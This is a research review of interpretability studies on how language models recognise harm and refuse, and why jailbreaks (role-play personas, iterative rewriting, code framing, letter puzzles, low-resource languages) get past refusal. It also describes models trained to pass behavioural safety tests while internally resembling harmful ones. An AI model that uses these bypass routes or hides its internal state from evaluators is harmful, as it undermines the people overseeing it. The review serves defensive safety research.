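A model computes new hidden states for every prompt, but its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. Researchers can delete some of the weights to test what the model can do without them. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (April 2026) looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

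They first disabled refusal in a copy of each model and collected its answers to harmful requests. They then scored every weight $w$ in the model by

$$I(w) = w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}, \qquad L = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request}).$$

The loss $L$ is high when the model gives the harmful answer a low probability. Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes $L$ by about $-I(w)$. Zeroing a weight with a score of −0.2 therefore raises the loss by about 0.2, which makes the harmful answer less likely. The researchers selected the weights with the most negative scores, left unchanged any that were also important for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero. They zeroed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

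After pruning, the models gave far fewer harmful answers, even when the researchers used methods that normally get around refusal. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, the pruned model tended to return to refusing. If they had also disabled refusal, it often produced incoherent text. General test scores changed little, but the models became worse at following instructions and refused more benign questions, including some about personal finance.

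The effect depended on which weights the researchers deleted. Deleting the same number of random weights of similar size changed almost nothing. When they tried to remove factual knowledge by the same method, factual accuracy and harmful answers both decreased, so the method does not isolate every ability.

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether the pruned models still understood harm. To measure detection, they asked the models whether a request was harmful and averaged the rate of "yes" on harmful requests with the rate of "no" on benign ones, so a model that always says "yes" scores 0.5. To measure explanation, they asked the models why a request was harmful and had another language model grade the answers. The pruned models largely kept both abilities.

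But the pruned models often refused to answer these questions too, so the researchers had to supply the start of each reply, using a neutral phrase for detection and the first ten tokens of an expected answer for explanation. The results show that the abilities survived, but not that the pruned models would normally use them. For explanation, the supplied words may also have revealed part of the answer.

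Like the reply-inversion test, the detection question measures a model's answers about harm, so it gives only indirect evidence about harmfulness recognition in the hidden states. The explanation task comes closer to testing comprehension, because a good answer usually requires identifying what the user wants. However, the wording of the question reveals that the request is harmful, so the task is not an independent test.

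Deleting weights that suppress harmful answers had the opposite effect, reducing refusal but leaving the model able to write such answers. Orgad and colleagues describe this as a double dissociation between refusing and producing harmful content. A model can therefore withhold a harmful answer because it refuses or not produce one because it no longer can, and its judgement of harm may be intact in both cases.

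The deletion did not erase what the models knew. Training on only 30 harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, although some of these had the form of harmful advice without usable content. In these experiments, the deleted weights were necessary for most harmful answers, but they were not sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights stops working altogether.

The separation appears to develop late in training. The researchers disabled refusal in OLMo-3-7B at successive stages of its training and measured how far they could reduce harmful answers for a fixed loss of general ability. The reduction was 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 94.1% after the next stage, which trains the model to favour some responses over others. Pace and colleagues tracked harmfulness directions in the same model family and found that they changed most during supervised fine-tuning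 and little afterwards. The later stage may have changed how the model produces harmful answers more than how it represents harm, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

### The same state with different later layers

A hidden state's effect also depends on the layers that process it. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues demonstrated this in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (June 2026) with models they had deliberately altered. They wanted to know whether a model could pass ordinary safety tests while its internal states resembled those of a harmful model.

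The researchers started with three small safety-trained models, which they call bases. From each base, they trained a harmful version that complies with harmful requests. They also trained an altered version that refuses these requests as the base does, even though its middle-layer hidden states at the last prompt token closely match those of the harmful version.

The patching experiment used 60 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the researchers saved the altered model's hidden states for every token at one middle layer. They copied these states into the base model as it processed the same prompt, then let the base model generate the answer. A separate classifier labelled whether the answer complied with the harmful request. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with the base model's own states and with those of the harmful version.

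| States placed in the base model | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own (control) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| From the altered model | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| From the harmful model | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.77 |

When the altered models answered the same 60 prompts themselves, they complied with 0%, 0% and 5% of them. Their later layers had learned to turn these middle-layer states into refusals, while the base model's had not. Between 98% and 100% of the patched answers passed a check for coherent text, so garbled output does not explain the result.

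Jiang and colleagues also tracked the states across layers, on a scale where 0 is the base's average state and 1 is the harmful version's. The altered models scored 0.98 or 0.99 at the patched layer, but only 0.10 to 0.41 at the last layer. A researcher who looked only at the middle layer would have expected these models to comply.

This scale measures how closely a model resembles one that complies, not how harmful a request is. Every prompt in the experiment was harmful, so the results concern refusal and don't measure whether the model recognises harm. The experiment did not test comprehension separately either, although an answer had to address the request to be judged compliant. The patch replaced the state of every prompt token, so it cannot show which token mattered. The researchers deliberately trained the mismatch into the models, and they present it as proof that such a model can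 exist, not as evidence that ordinary training produces one.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Experiments that average over many prompts can hide differences between jailbreaks. One jailbreak might weaken a signal of harm, while another strengthens signals that normally accompany harmless requests. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) therefore looks for the smallest set of internal changes that makes a model refuse a particular jailbreak.

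Their method needs two versions of the same request: a plain one that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It divides hidden states into the features of a sparse autoencoder, many of which have a recognisable meaning. Each possible change takes one feature at one token of the jailbreak run and sets it to its value in the refused run. Trying every combination would take too long, so the method estimates each effect:

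$$\Delta D \approx \big(\nabla_{h_i} D \cdot v\big)\,\big((h_i^{\text{plain}} - h_i^{\text{jailbreak}})\cdot v\big).$$

$D$ measures how much the two runs differ in their probabilities for the first token of the reply. The vector $v$ is the feature's direction, and $h_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$. For example, if raising a feature by one unit would lower $D$ by 0.3, and the feature is two units higher in the refused run, then copying that higher value into the other run should lower $D$ by about 0.6. The method makes the change with the largest predicted reduction, then recalculates every estimate and repeats, because one change can alter the effect of the next.

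On Llama-3.1-8B, an average of six to eight changes in the early layers restored the first token of the refusal. Two earlier methods, which averaged their estimates across tokens and chose all the changes at once, generally failed to restore it even with 20 changes. Gemma-3-27B needed about nine changes in its intermediate layers.

The most useful token positions shifted with depth. In Llama's early layers, the method mostly changed tokens in the user's text. By the middle layers, it tended to change punctuation and the chat-template tokens after the request. This fits the idea that information from the request collects near the end of the prompt and determines whether the model refuses. It may also reflect the method itself, because a change made to an early token at a later layer has fewer layers left in which to affect the reply.

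In one case, the jailbreak included a claim that the model was operating in a special mode. Two changes at layer 11 restored refusal. One, at a template token, strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests. The other, at a punctuation mark, weakened a feature that responds to harmless coding requests. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak had suppressed a sign of harm and made the request resemble ordinary programming. Their layer 3 explanation was harder to interpret. It took five changes, and the last strengthened a feature usually associated with harmless questions.

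These explanations describe changes sufficient to restore the opening of a refusal. Other small sets of changes might work as well, so the chosen ones need not be those the jailbreak made. The method also selects changes for their effect on the first token, so it can find features that promote refusal without representing harm. A matching first token does not guarantee a refusal, since a reply that opens with "I" may go on to comply. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that this measure sometimes fails and that some features are difficult to interpret.

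### What a restored refusal cannot show

A change that makes a model refuse a jailbreak may have restored the link between harm and refusal, or it may have made the model refuse similar prompts, harmful or not. Testing only the jailbreak cannot distinguish these outcomes. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured the difference for four methods of repairing unsafe behaviour. They call these methods activation patching, but all four steer hidden states instead of copying them from one run to another.

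For each of four models, the researchers began with 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. For each prompt, they created 19 variants that kept the harmful aim but changed the wording, spelling, punctuation or language. They also created 10 similar but benign prompts, five that kept the original's structure and five that reused its alarming words. A good repair should make the model refuse the harmful prompts and still answer the benign ones.

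The table shows the harm gap within these sets of similar prompts for two models and three of the methods. AST adds a refusal direction to every prompt, CAST adds it only when the hidden states match a chosen pattern, and AdaSteer adjusts the direction's strength based on a harmfulness signal.

| Model and method | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Harm gap (points) | Change in MMLU (points) |
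|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no steering | 31.2% | 2.9% | 28.3 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AST | 88.4% | 52.2% | 36.2 | −6.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CAST | 81.5% | 29.2% | 52.3 | −0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdaSteer | 88.5% | 34.7% | 53.8 | −5.81 |
| Gemma-3-4B, no steering | 18.2% | 1.2% | 17.0 | – |
| Gemma-3-4B, AST | 87.1% | 71.6% | 15.5 | −17.20 |
| Gemma-3-4B, CAST | 58.5% | 23.2% | 35.3 | −0.52 |
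| Gemma-3-4B, AdaSteer | 87.6% | 13.3% | 74.3 | −4.00 |

AST and AdaSteer were almost equally effective on harmful prompts with Gemma, but AST also made the model refuse most of the benign prompts. The harm gap with AST was slightly smaller than with no steering.

General ability tests can miss this damage. CAST lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 0.07 points and Gemma's by 0.52, but the share of nearby benign prompts they answered fell by 26.3 and 22.0 points. MMLU contains few questions that resemble a jailbreak, so a model can become much more likely to refuse such prompts with little change in its score.

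A fourth method, AlphaSteer, caused a different kind of damage. It made Llama refuse many benign prompts that shared the structure of a harmful one, but few that shared only its words. With this method, a request's structure appears to have triggered refusal even when the harmful aim had been removed.

Canesse and colleagues did not test the transfer of individual states or features, so their figures do not measure the collateral damage from those methods. The same check would still be useful for a jailbreak explanation such as Kumar and Ahuja's. An experimenter could put a benign request inside the same jailbreak framing and make the same feature changes. If the model then refused the benign request too, the changes would produce refusal without explaining why the model had failed to act on the harm in the original request.

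## Which jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal in place?

A jailbreak might weaken a model's recognition of harm, the refusal that normally follows, or both. If the harmfulness signal remains, a detector could read it from the hidden states before the model answers. Role-play, rewriting and code framing appear to differ in whether they leave the signal in place, although this also varies between models.

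### Four directions

The most direct comparison comes from *HARC*, a July 2026 paper that measures harmfulness and refusal both before and during the answer. The researchers studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed two prompt directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, taking harmfulness at the last instruction token and refusal at the last prompt token, as Zhao and colleagues had done. They then computed two more from hidden states averaged over the first 32 tokens of the answer:

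$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{answer}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{answer}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average for harmful answers, benign answers or refusals. The models normally refuse the harmful requests, so the researchers removed the refusal direction to get harmful answers.

At layer 12 of Llama's 32 layers, the four directions largely overlapped. At layer 27, the prompt and answer directions for each concept were still similar, but the harmfulness directions were almost at right angles to the refusal directions. The researchers compared the jailbreaks at layer 27, using only prompts that had worked.

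They tested three families. Role-play prompts give the model a persona that supposedly has no restrictions. In iterative rewriting, a second model keeps rephrasing a request until the target model answers it. Code-framed prompts present the request as a programming task. Llama's signals were as follows:

| Prompt | Harmfulness before the answer | Refusal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
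|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Role-play | High | Suppressed | High |
| Iterative rewriting | Below zero | High | High |
| Code framing | Near zero | Near zero | Moderate |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |

The harmfulness readings did not depend on choosing layer 27. Role-play prompts had a positive harmfulness score from layer 12 to layer 28, rewritten prompts had a negative one at nearly every layer, and code-framed prompts stayed near zero throughout.

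The pattern is less clear in Qwen. Code-framed prompts again looked harmless, but role-play and rewritten prompts had moderate to high readings on both directions. The result for rewritten prompts is hard to reconcile with another passage in the paper, according to which rewriting lowered harmfulness below zero in both models. The researchers found similar sets of directions in three more model families but report the jailbreak comparison only for Llama and Qwen.

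Where the harmful words appear in a prompt may also affect the result. In a jailbreak, the last instruction token is the last token of the whole disguised instruction, which may come well after the harmful request. A prompt that ends with the request in plain words could have a higher harmfulness score at that token than one that ends with code, even if the model recognised harm equally well in both.

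### Belief scores for jailbreak prompts

Zhao and colleagues provide further evidence that a jailbreak can suppress refusal without removing the harm signal. They applied their belief scores for harmfulness and refusal to several categories of jailbreak. The refusal scores were negative overall, but harmfulness scores remained high for some prompts.

They conclude that some jailbreaks suppress refusal directly without reversing the model's judgement of harm. On one slide they leave out "some" and say that models identify the jailbroken prompts as harmful, but the published results support only the narrower claim.

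Their harmfulness detector worked particularly well on persuasion prompts, which argue for a request or give it a respectable purpose. This suggests that persuasion often leaves the harm signal in place, whereas *HARC* found that iterative rewriting reversed the signal in Llama. Both techniques reword the request, so rewording alone does not determine what happens to the signal.

Attacks that change only the reply cannot alter the harm signal in the prompt. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that under such an attack, the prompts a small model answered scored about as high for harmfulness as those it refused (0.975 and 0.966).

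### Signals that return too late

The harm signal can also reappear after the model begins to answer. In *HARC*, answers to role-play and rewritten prompts had high harmfulness readings, similar to those for plain harmful requests. Readings for answers to code-framed prompts were weaker, but still distinguishable from those for harmless answers. *HARC* concludes that a model can recognise harmful content while writing it, even if it did not recognise the request as harmful.

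A few dozen tokens into the answer, the model is also processing its own harmful text, which may no longer be disguised. The signal may therefore be a response to the answer itself, rather than a recovery of the model's earlier recognition of the request.

*HARC* attributes the failure to stop to timing. A helpful opening makes more help likely, so by the time the signals return, the model is already likely to complete the answer. The paper also cites earlier evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. The researchers did not test the timing explanation, for example by restoring the refusal signal at different points in the answer.

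The high refusal readings are harder to interpret than the harmfulness readings. The answer's refusal direction points from harmful answers towards refusals, so a harmful answer should score low on it. But the researchers plotted each type of prompt at the answer token where its signal peaked, so a brief warning in an otherwise compliant answer might produce a high refusal reading.

### Comparing representations with circuits

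He, Wang and colleagues tested seven jailbreak methods on five Llama and Vicuna models to find which parts of a model jailbreaks affect (*JailbreakScope*, USENIX Security 2026). They compared what probes detected in the hidden states with the activity of a circuit, a small set of components that together perform a function.

They trained three kinds of classifier as probes to separate harmful from safe prompts at the last prompt token. They then applied the probes to jailbreaks and called a prompt more "deceptive" the higher the probability a probe assigned to it being safe.

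To find the circuit, they scored each component $c$ by how much its output favoured a refusal word over an answering word:

$$r_c(x) = F_c(x)\cdot W_U[w_-] - F_c(x)\cdot W_U[w_+].$$

$F_c(x)$ is the component's output for prompt $x$, and $W_U$ is the same matrix as in the logit lens. For Llama-2-7B, the refusal word $w_-$ was "Sorry" and the answering word $w_+$ was "Sure". If a component adds 3 to the score for "Sorry" and 1 to the score for "Sure", its refusal score is 2.

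Only a few components had a large effect. In Llama-2-7B, one attention head in layer 21 strongly promoted refusal and another in layer 26 promoted answering. The same two heads stood out in Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned Llama model.

The table shows how active these heads were in Llama-2-7B, scaled so that the refusal head averages 1 on plain harmful requests and the answering head averages 1 on safe ones.

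| Prompt | Answering head | Refusal head | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe request | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.08 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Rewriting inside another task (ReNeLLM) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Code framing (CodeChameleon) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Machine-optimised suffix (GCG) | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Iterative rewriting (PAIR) | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Evolved templates (GPTFuzz) | 0.07 | 0.28 | −0.21 |
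| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 0.02 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | −1.02 |

Jailbreaks differed in how much they suppressed refusal components and strengthened answering ones in tests by He and colleagues, who nevertheless say that every jailbreak does both. Iterative rewriting and optimised suffixes left the refusal head almost unchanged, and the two evolved methods barely activated the answering head. The effect also depends on the model. Rewriting inside another task reduced the refusal head's activity to 0.04 in Llama-2-13B but left it at 1.00 in Vicuna-7B.

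Across individual jailbreak prompts, the difference between the two heads correlated with the probe's probability that the prompt was safe, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.79 in the five models. Prompts that shifted the circuit towards answering therefore tended to have a higher probability of being safe, according to the probe.

Some of this agreement comes from the method, because the researchers used the probe's direction to choose the words that define the circuit. For two of the three probes, one end of that direction pointed towards words such as "Sure" and the other towards words such as "cannot". The researchers also took their readings at the last prompt token, where Zhao and colleagues had found that hidden states group by whether the model refuses. Both measurements may therefore mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

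The study therefore can't show which jailbreaks preserve harmfulness recognition. In Llama-2-7B, the probes classified nested fiction as safe at every layer. The model may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it at the last instruction token without preparing to refuse. Probing both tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why rewriting succeeds despite an active refusal signal

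*HARC* found a strong refusal signal even for rewritten prompts that obtained harmful answers. Rewriting may work by raising the answering head's value while the refusal head's stays high. In Llama-2-7B, iterative rewriting left the refusal head at 1.00 but raised the answering head from −0.02 to 0.98. In Llama-3-8B, which is closer to the Llama model in *HARC*, the refusal head remained at 0.91 while the answering head rose from −0.34 to 0.78.

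A jailbreak can succeed without weakening the refusal signal, because a model's reply depends on how the scores of possible openings compare. Suppose a plain harmful request gives a refusal opening a score of 4 and a helpful opening a score of 0. If rewriting the request leaves the first score unchanged and raises the second to 5, the helpful opening becomes $e^{5-4}\approx 2.7$ times as likely as the refusal.

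He and colleagues also found replies in which the model apologised and declined, then continued with the requested content. For one rewritten prompt, the logit lens showed refusal words from the middle layers to the last, with no answering words among the top candidates. A refusal signal before such a reply correctly predicts its opening but not what follows. The probe also scored the prompts that led to these replies as less safe than prompts that had similar circuit activity but produced a direct answer.

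Refusal might also depend on the harmfulness signal. *HARC* suggests that rewritten requests resemble educational or safety material, which would explain why their harmfulness score can fall below that of ordinary harmless prompts. Without support from the harmfulness signal, an active refusal signal might be too weak to determine the reply. Neither paper tested this by raising the harmfulness signal in rewritten prompts or by switching off the answering head.

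### Coupling harmfulness to refusal

The *HARC* researchers used their findings to design a training method that raises both signals together on harmful requests. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the same measure for refusal at the last prompt token. The losses for harmful and harmless requests are

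$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}}),$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\,p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

with $m=0.5$. If a harmful request has a harmfulness reading of 0.4 and a refusal reading of −0.1, its loss is $0.1+0.6=0.7$. Training lowers this loss mainly by raising the refusal reading. The method applies the same losses to the answer's two directions, so that refusal can also respond to harm that becomes apparent during generation.

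Two further terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's. Training changes only a small set of added weights, about 1% of the size of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers recompute the directions every 200 steps because the hidden states shift during training.

Each loss term can fall without the other changing, so the method trains the harmfulness and refusal signals to occur together but does not guarantee that refusal causally depends on harmfulness.

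A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the average to the attack score in the table, which runs from 0 to 1. This score is not the share of attacks that succeeded, because a score of 0.5 could mean that half the answers were fully harmful or that all of them were partly harmful.

| Test | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
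| Iterative rewriting | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| Code framing | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Average of the four attacks | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |

The model's general ability hardly changed. These attack results do not include the persona prompts that showed the clearest separation between harm and refusal. After training, the model's hidden states for those prompts moved towards its hidden states for plain harmful requests, but the paper does not report how often the model still answered the persona prompts.

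Ordinary refusal training and protection for harmless answers produced much of the improvement without coupling. In a comparison that left out nested fiction, these two terms alone lowered Llama's average attack score from 0.492 to 0.233, and adding coupling lowered it to 0.120. The two terms thus account for about 70% of the total reduction in Llama and about half in Qwen.

Coupling the prompt signals alone gave Llama an average of 0.120, and coupling the answer signals alone gave 0.113. Coupling both was no better against attacks, although it produced the fewest refusals of harmless requests.

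After training, code-framed prompts were still difficult to stop and still looked harmless in the hidden states. The paper's explanation is that there was too little signal for the loss to amplify. This is unconvincing because the gradient of a cosine similarity is largest when the two vectors are at right angles. The training set also contained none of the code-framed test prompts, so the simpler explanation is that learning from other harmful requests did not carry over to code-framed ones.

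Larger models show a similar result with a greater side effect. The average attack score fell from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen2.5-72B, but the Qwen model's refusals on CoCoNot, another test of excessive refusal, rose from 2.7% to 14.8%. Anyone who can retrain the model can also remove the protection easily, since about 160 harmful examples were enough. The researchers did not test attacks designed specifically to defeat it.

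### A request understood only while answering

A model may lack a harm signal because it has not yet worked out what a request means, rather than because it understood the request and failed to recognise its harm. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces such a case.

The team studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which divide a model's computation into interpretable features and trace how they contribute to a chosen output token. When a user asked directly how to make a bomb, features for "bomb" and "make" together activated features for making a bomb. Those in turn activated features for harmful requests, which led the model to refuse.

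The jailbreak hid the word "bomb" in a letter puzzle. It asked how to make the thing the solution named and told the model not to reason first. The model wrote the word, gave a sentence of general information, and declined to provide details.

The graph showed that the model had not solved the puzzle before it began writing the right word. Separate operations extracted different letters, and each made the correct output more likely, but their results did not combine into an internal representation of a bomb. The model also had about a 10% chance of getting the end of the word wrong.

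Even after writing the word, the model did not connect it with the user's request to make the thing it named. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals reached only about 30% and 10% of the peak activity they showed when the request was made directly.

To test whether the missing connection mattered, the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature as the model wrote the word "bomb", at ten times the strength the feature later reached. This activated harmful-request features and could make the model refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general raised the chance of refusal to no more than 6%. The model had identified the subject of the request but had not combined it with the action the user wanted.

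The two came together when the model restated the task at the start of its answer. The features for making a bomb then rose to about 80% of the strength they had on the direct request, but the model had only about a 5% chance of starting a refusal at that point. It usually finished its sentence before declining, which fits the explanation in *HARC* that recognition can come too late to stop an answer the model has already started.

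The graph did not fully explain the delay because it could not show the important role of attention. When the researchers suppressed features linked to starting a new sentence, the model continued to comply if attention was free to adjust, but refused without first saying "However" if they held attention fixed.

A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) found the opposite failure with a slightly different puzzle. The prompt gave the letters of "bomb" separately, and the model refused to explain how to make one. The graph contained no features specifically for making a bomb, so the researchers asked about detecting a bomb instead. The model still refused, and its reply wrongly implied that the user wanted to make one.

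Anthropic could not identify the cause of this refusal and describes the result as preliminary. But the result shows why a refused prompt that looks almost identical to a successful jailbreak can be a poor comparison. The model may be refusing because of the format, without understanding what the user wants.

### Matching jailbreaks to failures

These results suggest a provisional classification:

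| Family | Best-fitting failure | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play with a persona | Flagged but answered | The pattern is clear in Llama but not in Qwen |
| Persuasion | Flagged but answered, for some prompts | The evidence comes mainly from a detector |
| Iterative rewriting | Understood but not flagged | Refusal remains active, and Qwen may differ |
| Code framing | Understood but not flagged | The model may not understand the request before answering |
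| Letter puzzle | Not understood until the answer had begun | The evidence covers one jailbreak in one model |

Nested fiction and the evolved prompts are missing from the table because the probes used by He and colleagues cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. Encoded requests could belong in more than one row, because a model that can decode a request when asked to may not decode it while answering it.

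None of the studies that compared jailbreak families tested comprehension independently. A detailed and relevant harmful answer shows that the model understood the request by the time it finished answering, but not that it understood the request before it started. This matters most for code framing, where a near-zero harmfulness score could mean either that the model understood the task but did not recognise it as harmful, or that it had not yet understood the request in the code.

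Rewriting a request raises a different problem, because the new wording may ask for something milder than the original. A low harmfulness score would then be partly correct. To check this, researchers could have people judge the rewritten request on its own and compare the model's answer with both that request and the attacker's original aim.

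## Why do models answer harmful requests in some languages that they refuse in English?

An accurate translation preserves the meaning of a request, so if a model refuses a request in English and answers it in Swahili, the difference must come from how the model processes the two languages. The model might understand the Swahili less well, understand it without recognising the harm, or recognise the harm and still not refuse.

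### The multilingual refusal gap

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) measured refusal in 23 languages. They used prompts from PolyRefuse, a set of machine-translated harmful and harmless requests, and added nine languages to it. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The ten languages with more than 1% counted as high-resource, and the six with less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) counted as low-resource.

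| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

Individual languages can differ greatly from these averages. In Amharic and Yoruba, whether a request was harmful made little difference to how often Qwen refused it. In Amharic, it refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones.

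The judge, another language model, was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals, the opposite of the rule in the harm-gap study. Such replies are probably common, since the smaller models that Nawal and colleagues tested misunderstood most requests in lower-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues did not test comprehension, so their figures cannot show how much of the gap comes from misunderstanding.

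### One refusal direction for many languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that models use a similar refusal direction across languages. Removing a direction computed from English prompts while models processed harmful requests substantially increased compliance in all 14 languages tested. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, usually bringing compliance close to or above 90%. Adding the English direction reduced compliance, to zero in most languages for Gemma-2-9B. These results are evidence against the explanation that a model refuses less in Swahili because it learned to refuse separately in each language and had little Swahili to learn from.

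Yoruba was the exception. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any intervention, compared with 1.9% in English. Adding the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The unmodified model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Removing the English direction raised all three to at least 97%, and the Belarusian direction also transferred well to most languages. But removing the Bashkir direction barely changed compliance in English, from 4.9% to 5.9%, and lowered it in Bashkir itself from 87.9% to 72%.

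The Bashkir result may reflect the method more than the language. The model refuses only about one in eight harmful requests in Bashkir, so the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts contains little refusal to capture. The direction also came from layer 30, whereas Bashkir's harmful-minus-harmless difference was most similar to the English direction around layers 35 to 40.

These experiments suggest that the models have a refusal mechanism that works across languages, but requests in some languages rarely activate it. Wang and colleagues proposed that this happens because harmful and harmless prompts are harder to tell apart in other languages than in English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score of 1 means the groups are perfectly distinct. In Llama, the score was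 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German.

However, the score for Yoruba was 0.32, so harmful and harmless prompts were better separated in Yoruba than in German by this measure. Overall separation therefore cannot explain why Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

### A shifted score and a fixed threshold

Aziz and colleagues instead looked at separation along a single harmfulness direction, which they computed from the ten high-resource languages using the final token of the prompt. Removing this direction at a middle layer reduced refusal of harmful requests in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama.

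They then used the same direction to score prompts in the other languages. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them, including some in which the models seldom refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages.

An invented example shows how a model could then fail to refuse. Suppose it refuses any prompt with a score above 5, and six prompts in each language have these scores:

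| Language | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Low-resource | 3, 4, 6 | 0, 1, 2 |

Every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one in the same language, so the AUROC is 1 in both languages. The model refuses all three harmful prompts in the high-resource language but only one in the low-resource language. A threshold of 2.5 would catch the other two, but in the high-resource language it would also stop the harmless prompt that scores 3. Adding 2.5 to the low-resource scores would catch them without changing the threshold.

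When Aziz and colleagues added the direction to the models' hidden states, the models refused more harmful requests in many low-resource settings. Qwen needed a stronger addition to reach its highest refusal rate in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, as expected from the shifted scores. This evidence is not conclusive, because adding such a direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

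It is also unclear whether the scores measure harm or refusal. The direction came from languages where the models refused most harmful prompts, and from a token where Zhao and colleagues had found that hidden states group by whether the model refuses. Refusal can't account for the separation in languages where the models answer nearly everything, but the scores might reflect a tendency to refuse that is too weak to change the reply.

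### Calibrating the threshold

To make refusal more selective, Aziz and colleagues built a classifier that decides whether to add the direction or remove it. The classifier reads ten directions taken from the high-resource languages and gives each prompt a score $g(x)$. If $g(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the method treats the prompt as harmful:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \lambda \hat v & \text{if } g(x) > \tau,\\ h - (\hat v^{\top} h)\,\hat v & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

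Here $\hat v$ is the harmfulness direction. The strength $\lambda$ is the upper quartile of harmful scores in the high-resource languages minus the lower quartile of harmless scores. In the invented example, these are 8.5 and 1.5, so $\lambda$ is 7 and the harmful prompt's score rises from 3 to 10.

The researchers trained the classifier on high-resource languages, either alone or with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. They judged it by selectivity, which is the harm gap without matched prompts. The averages for the six low-resource languages were:

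| Model | Unmodified | High-resource data only | With 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

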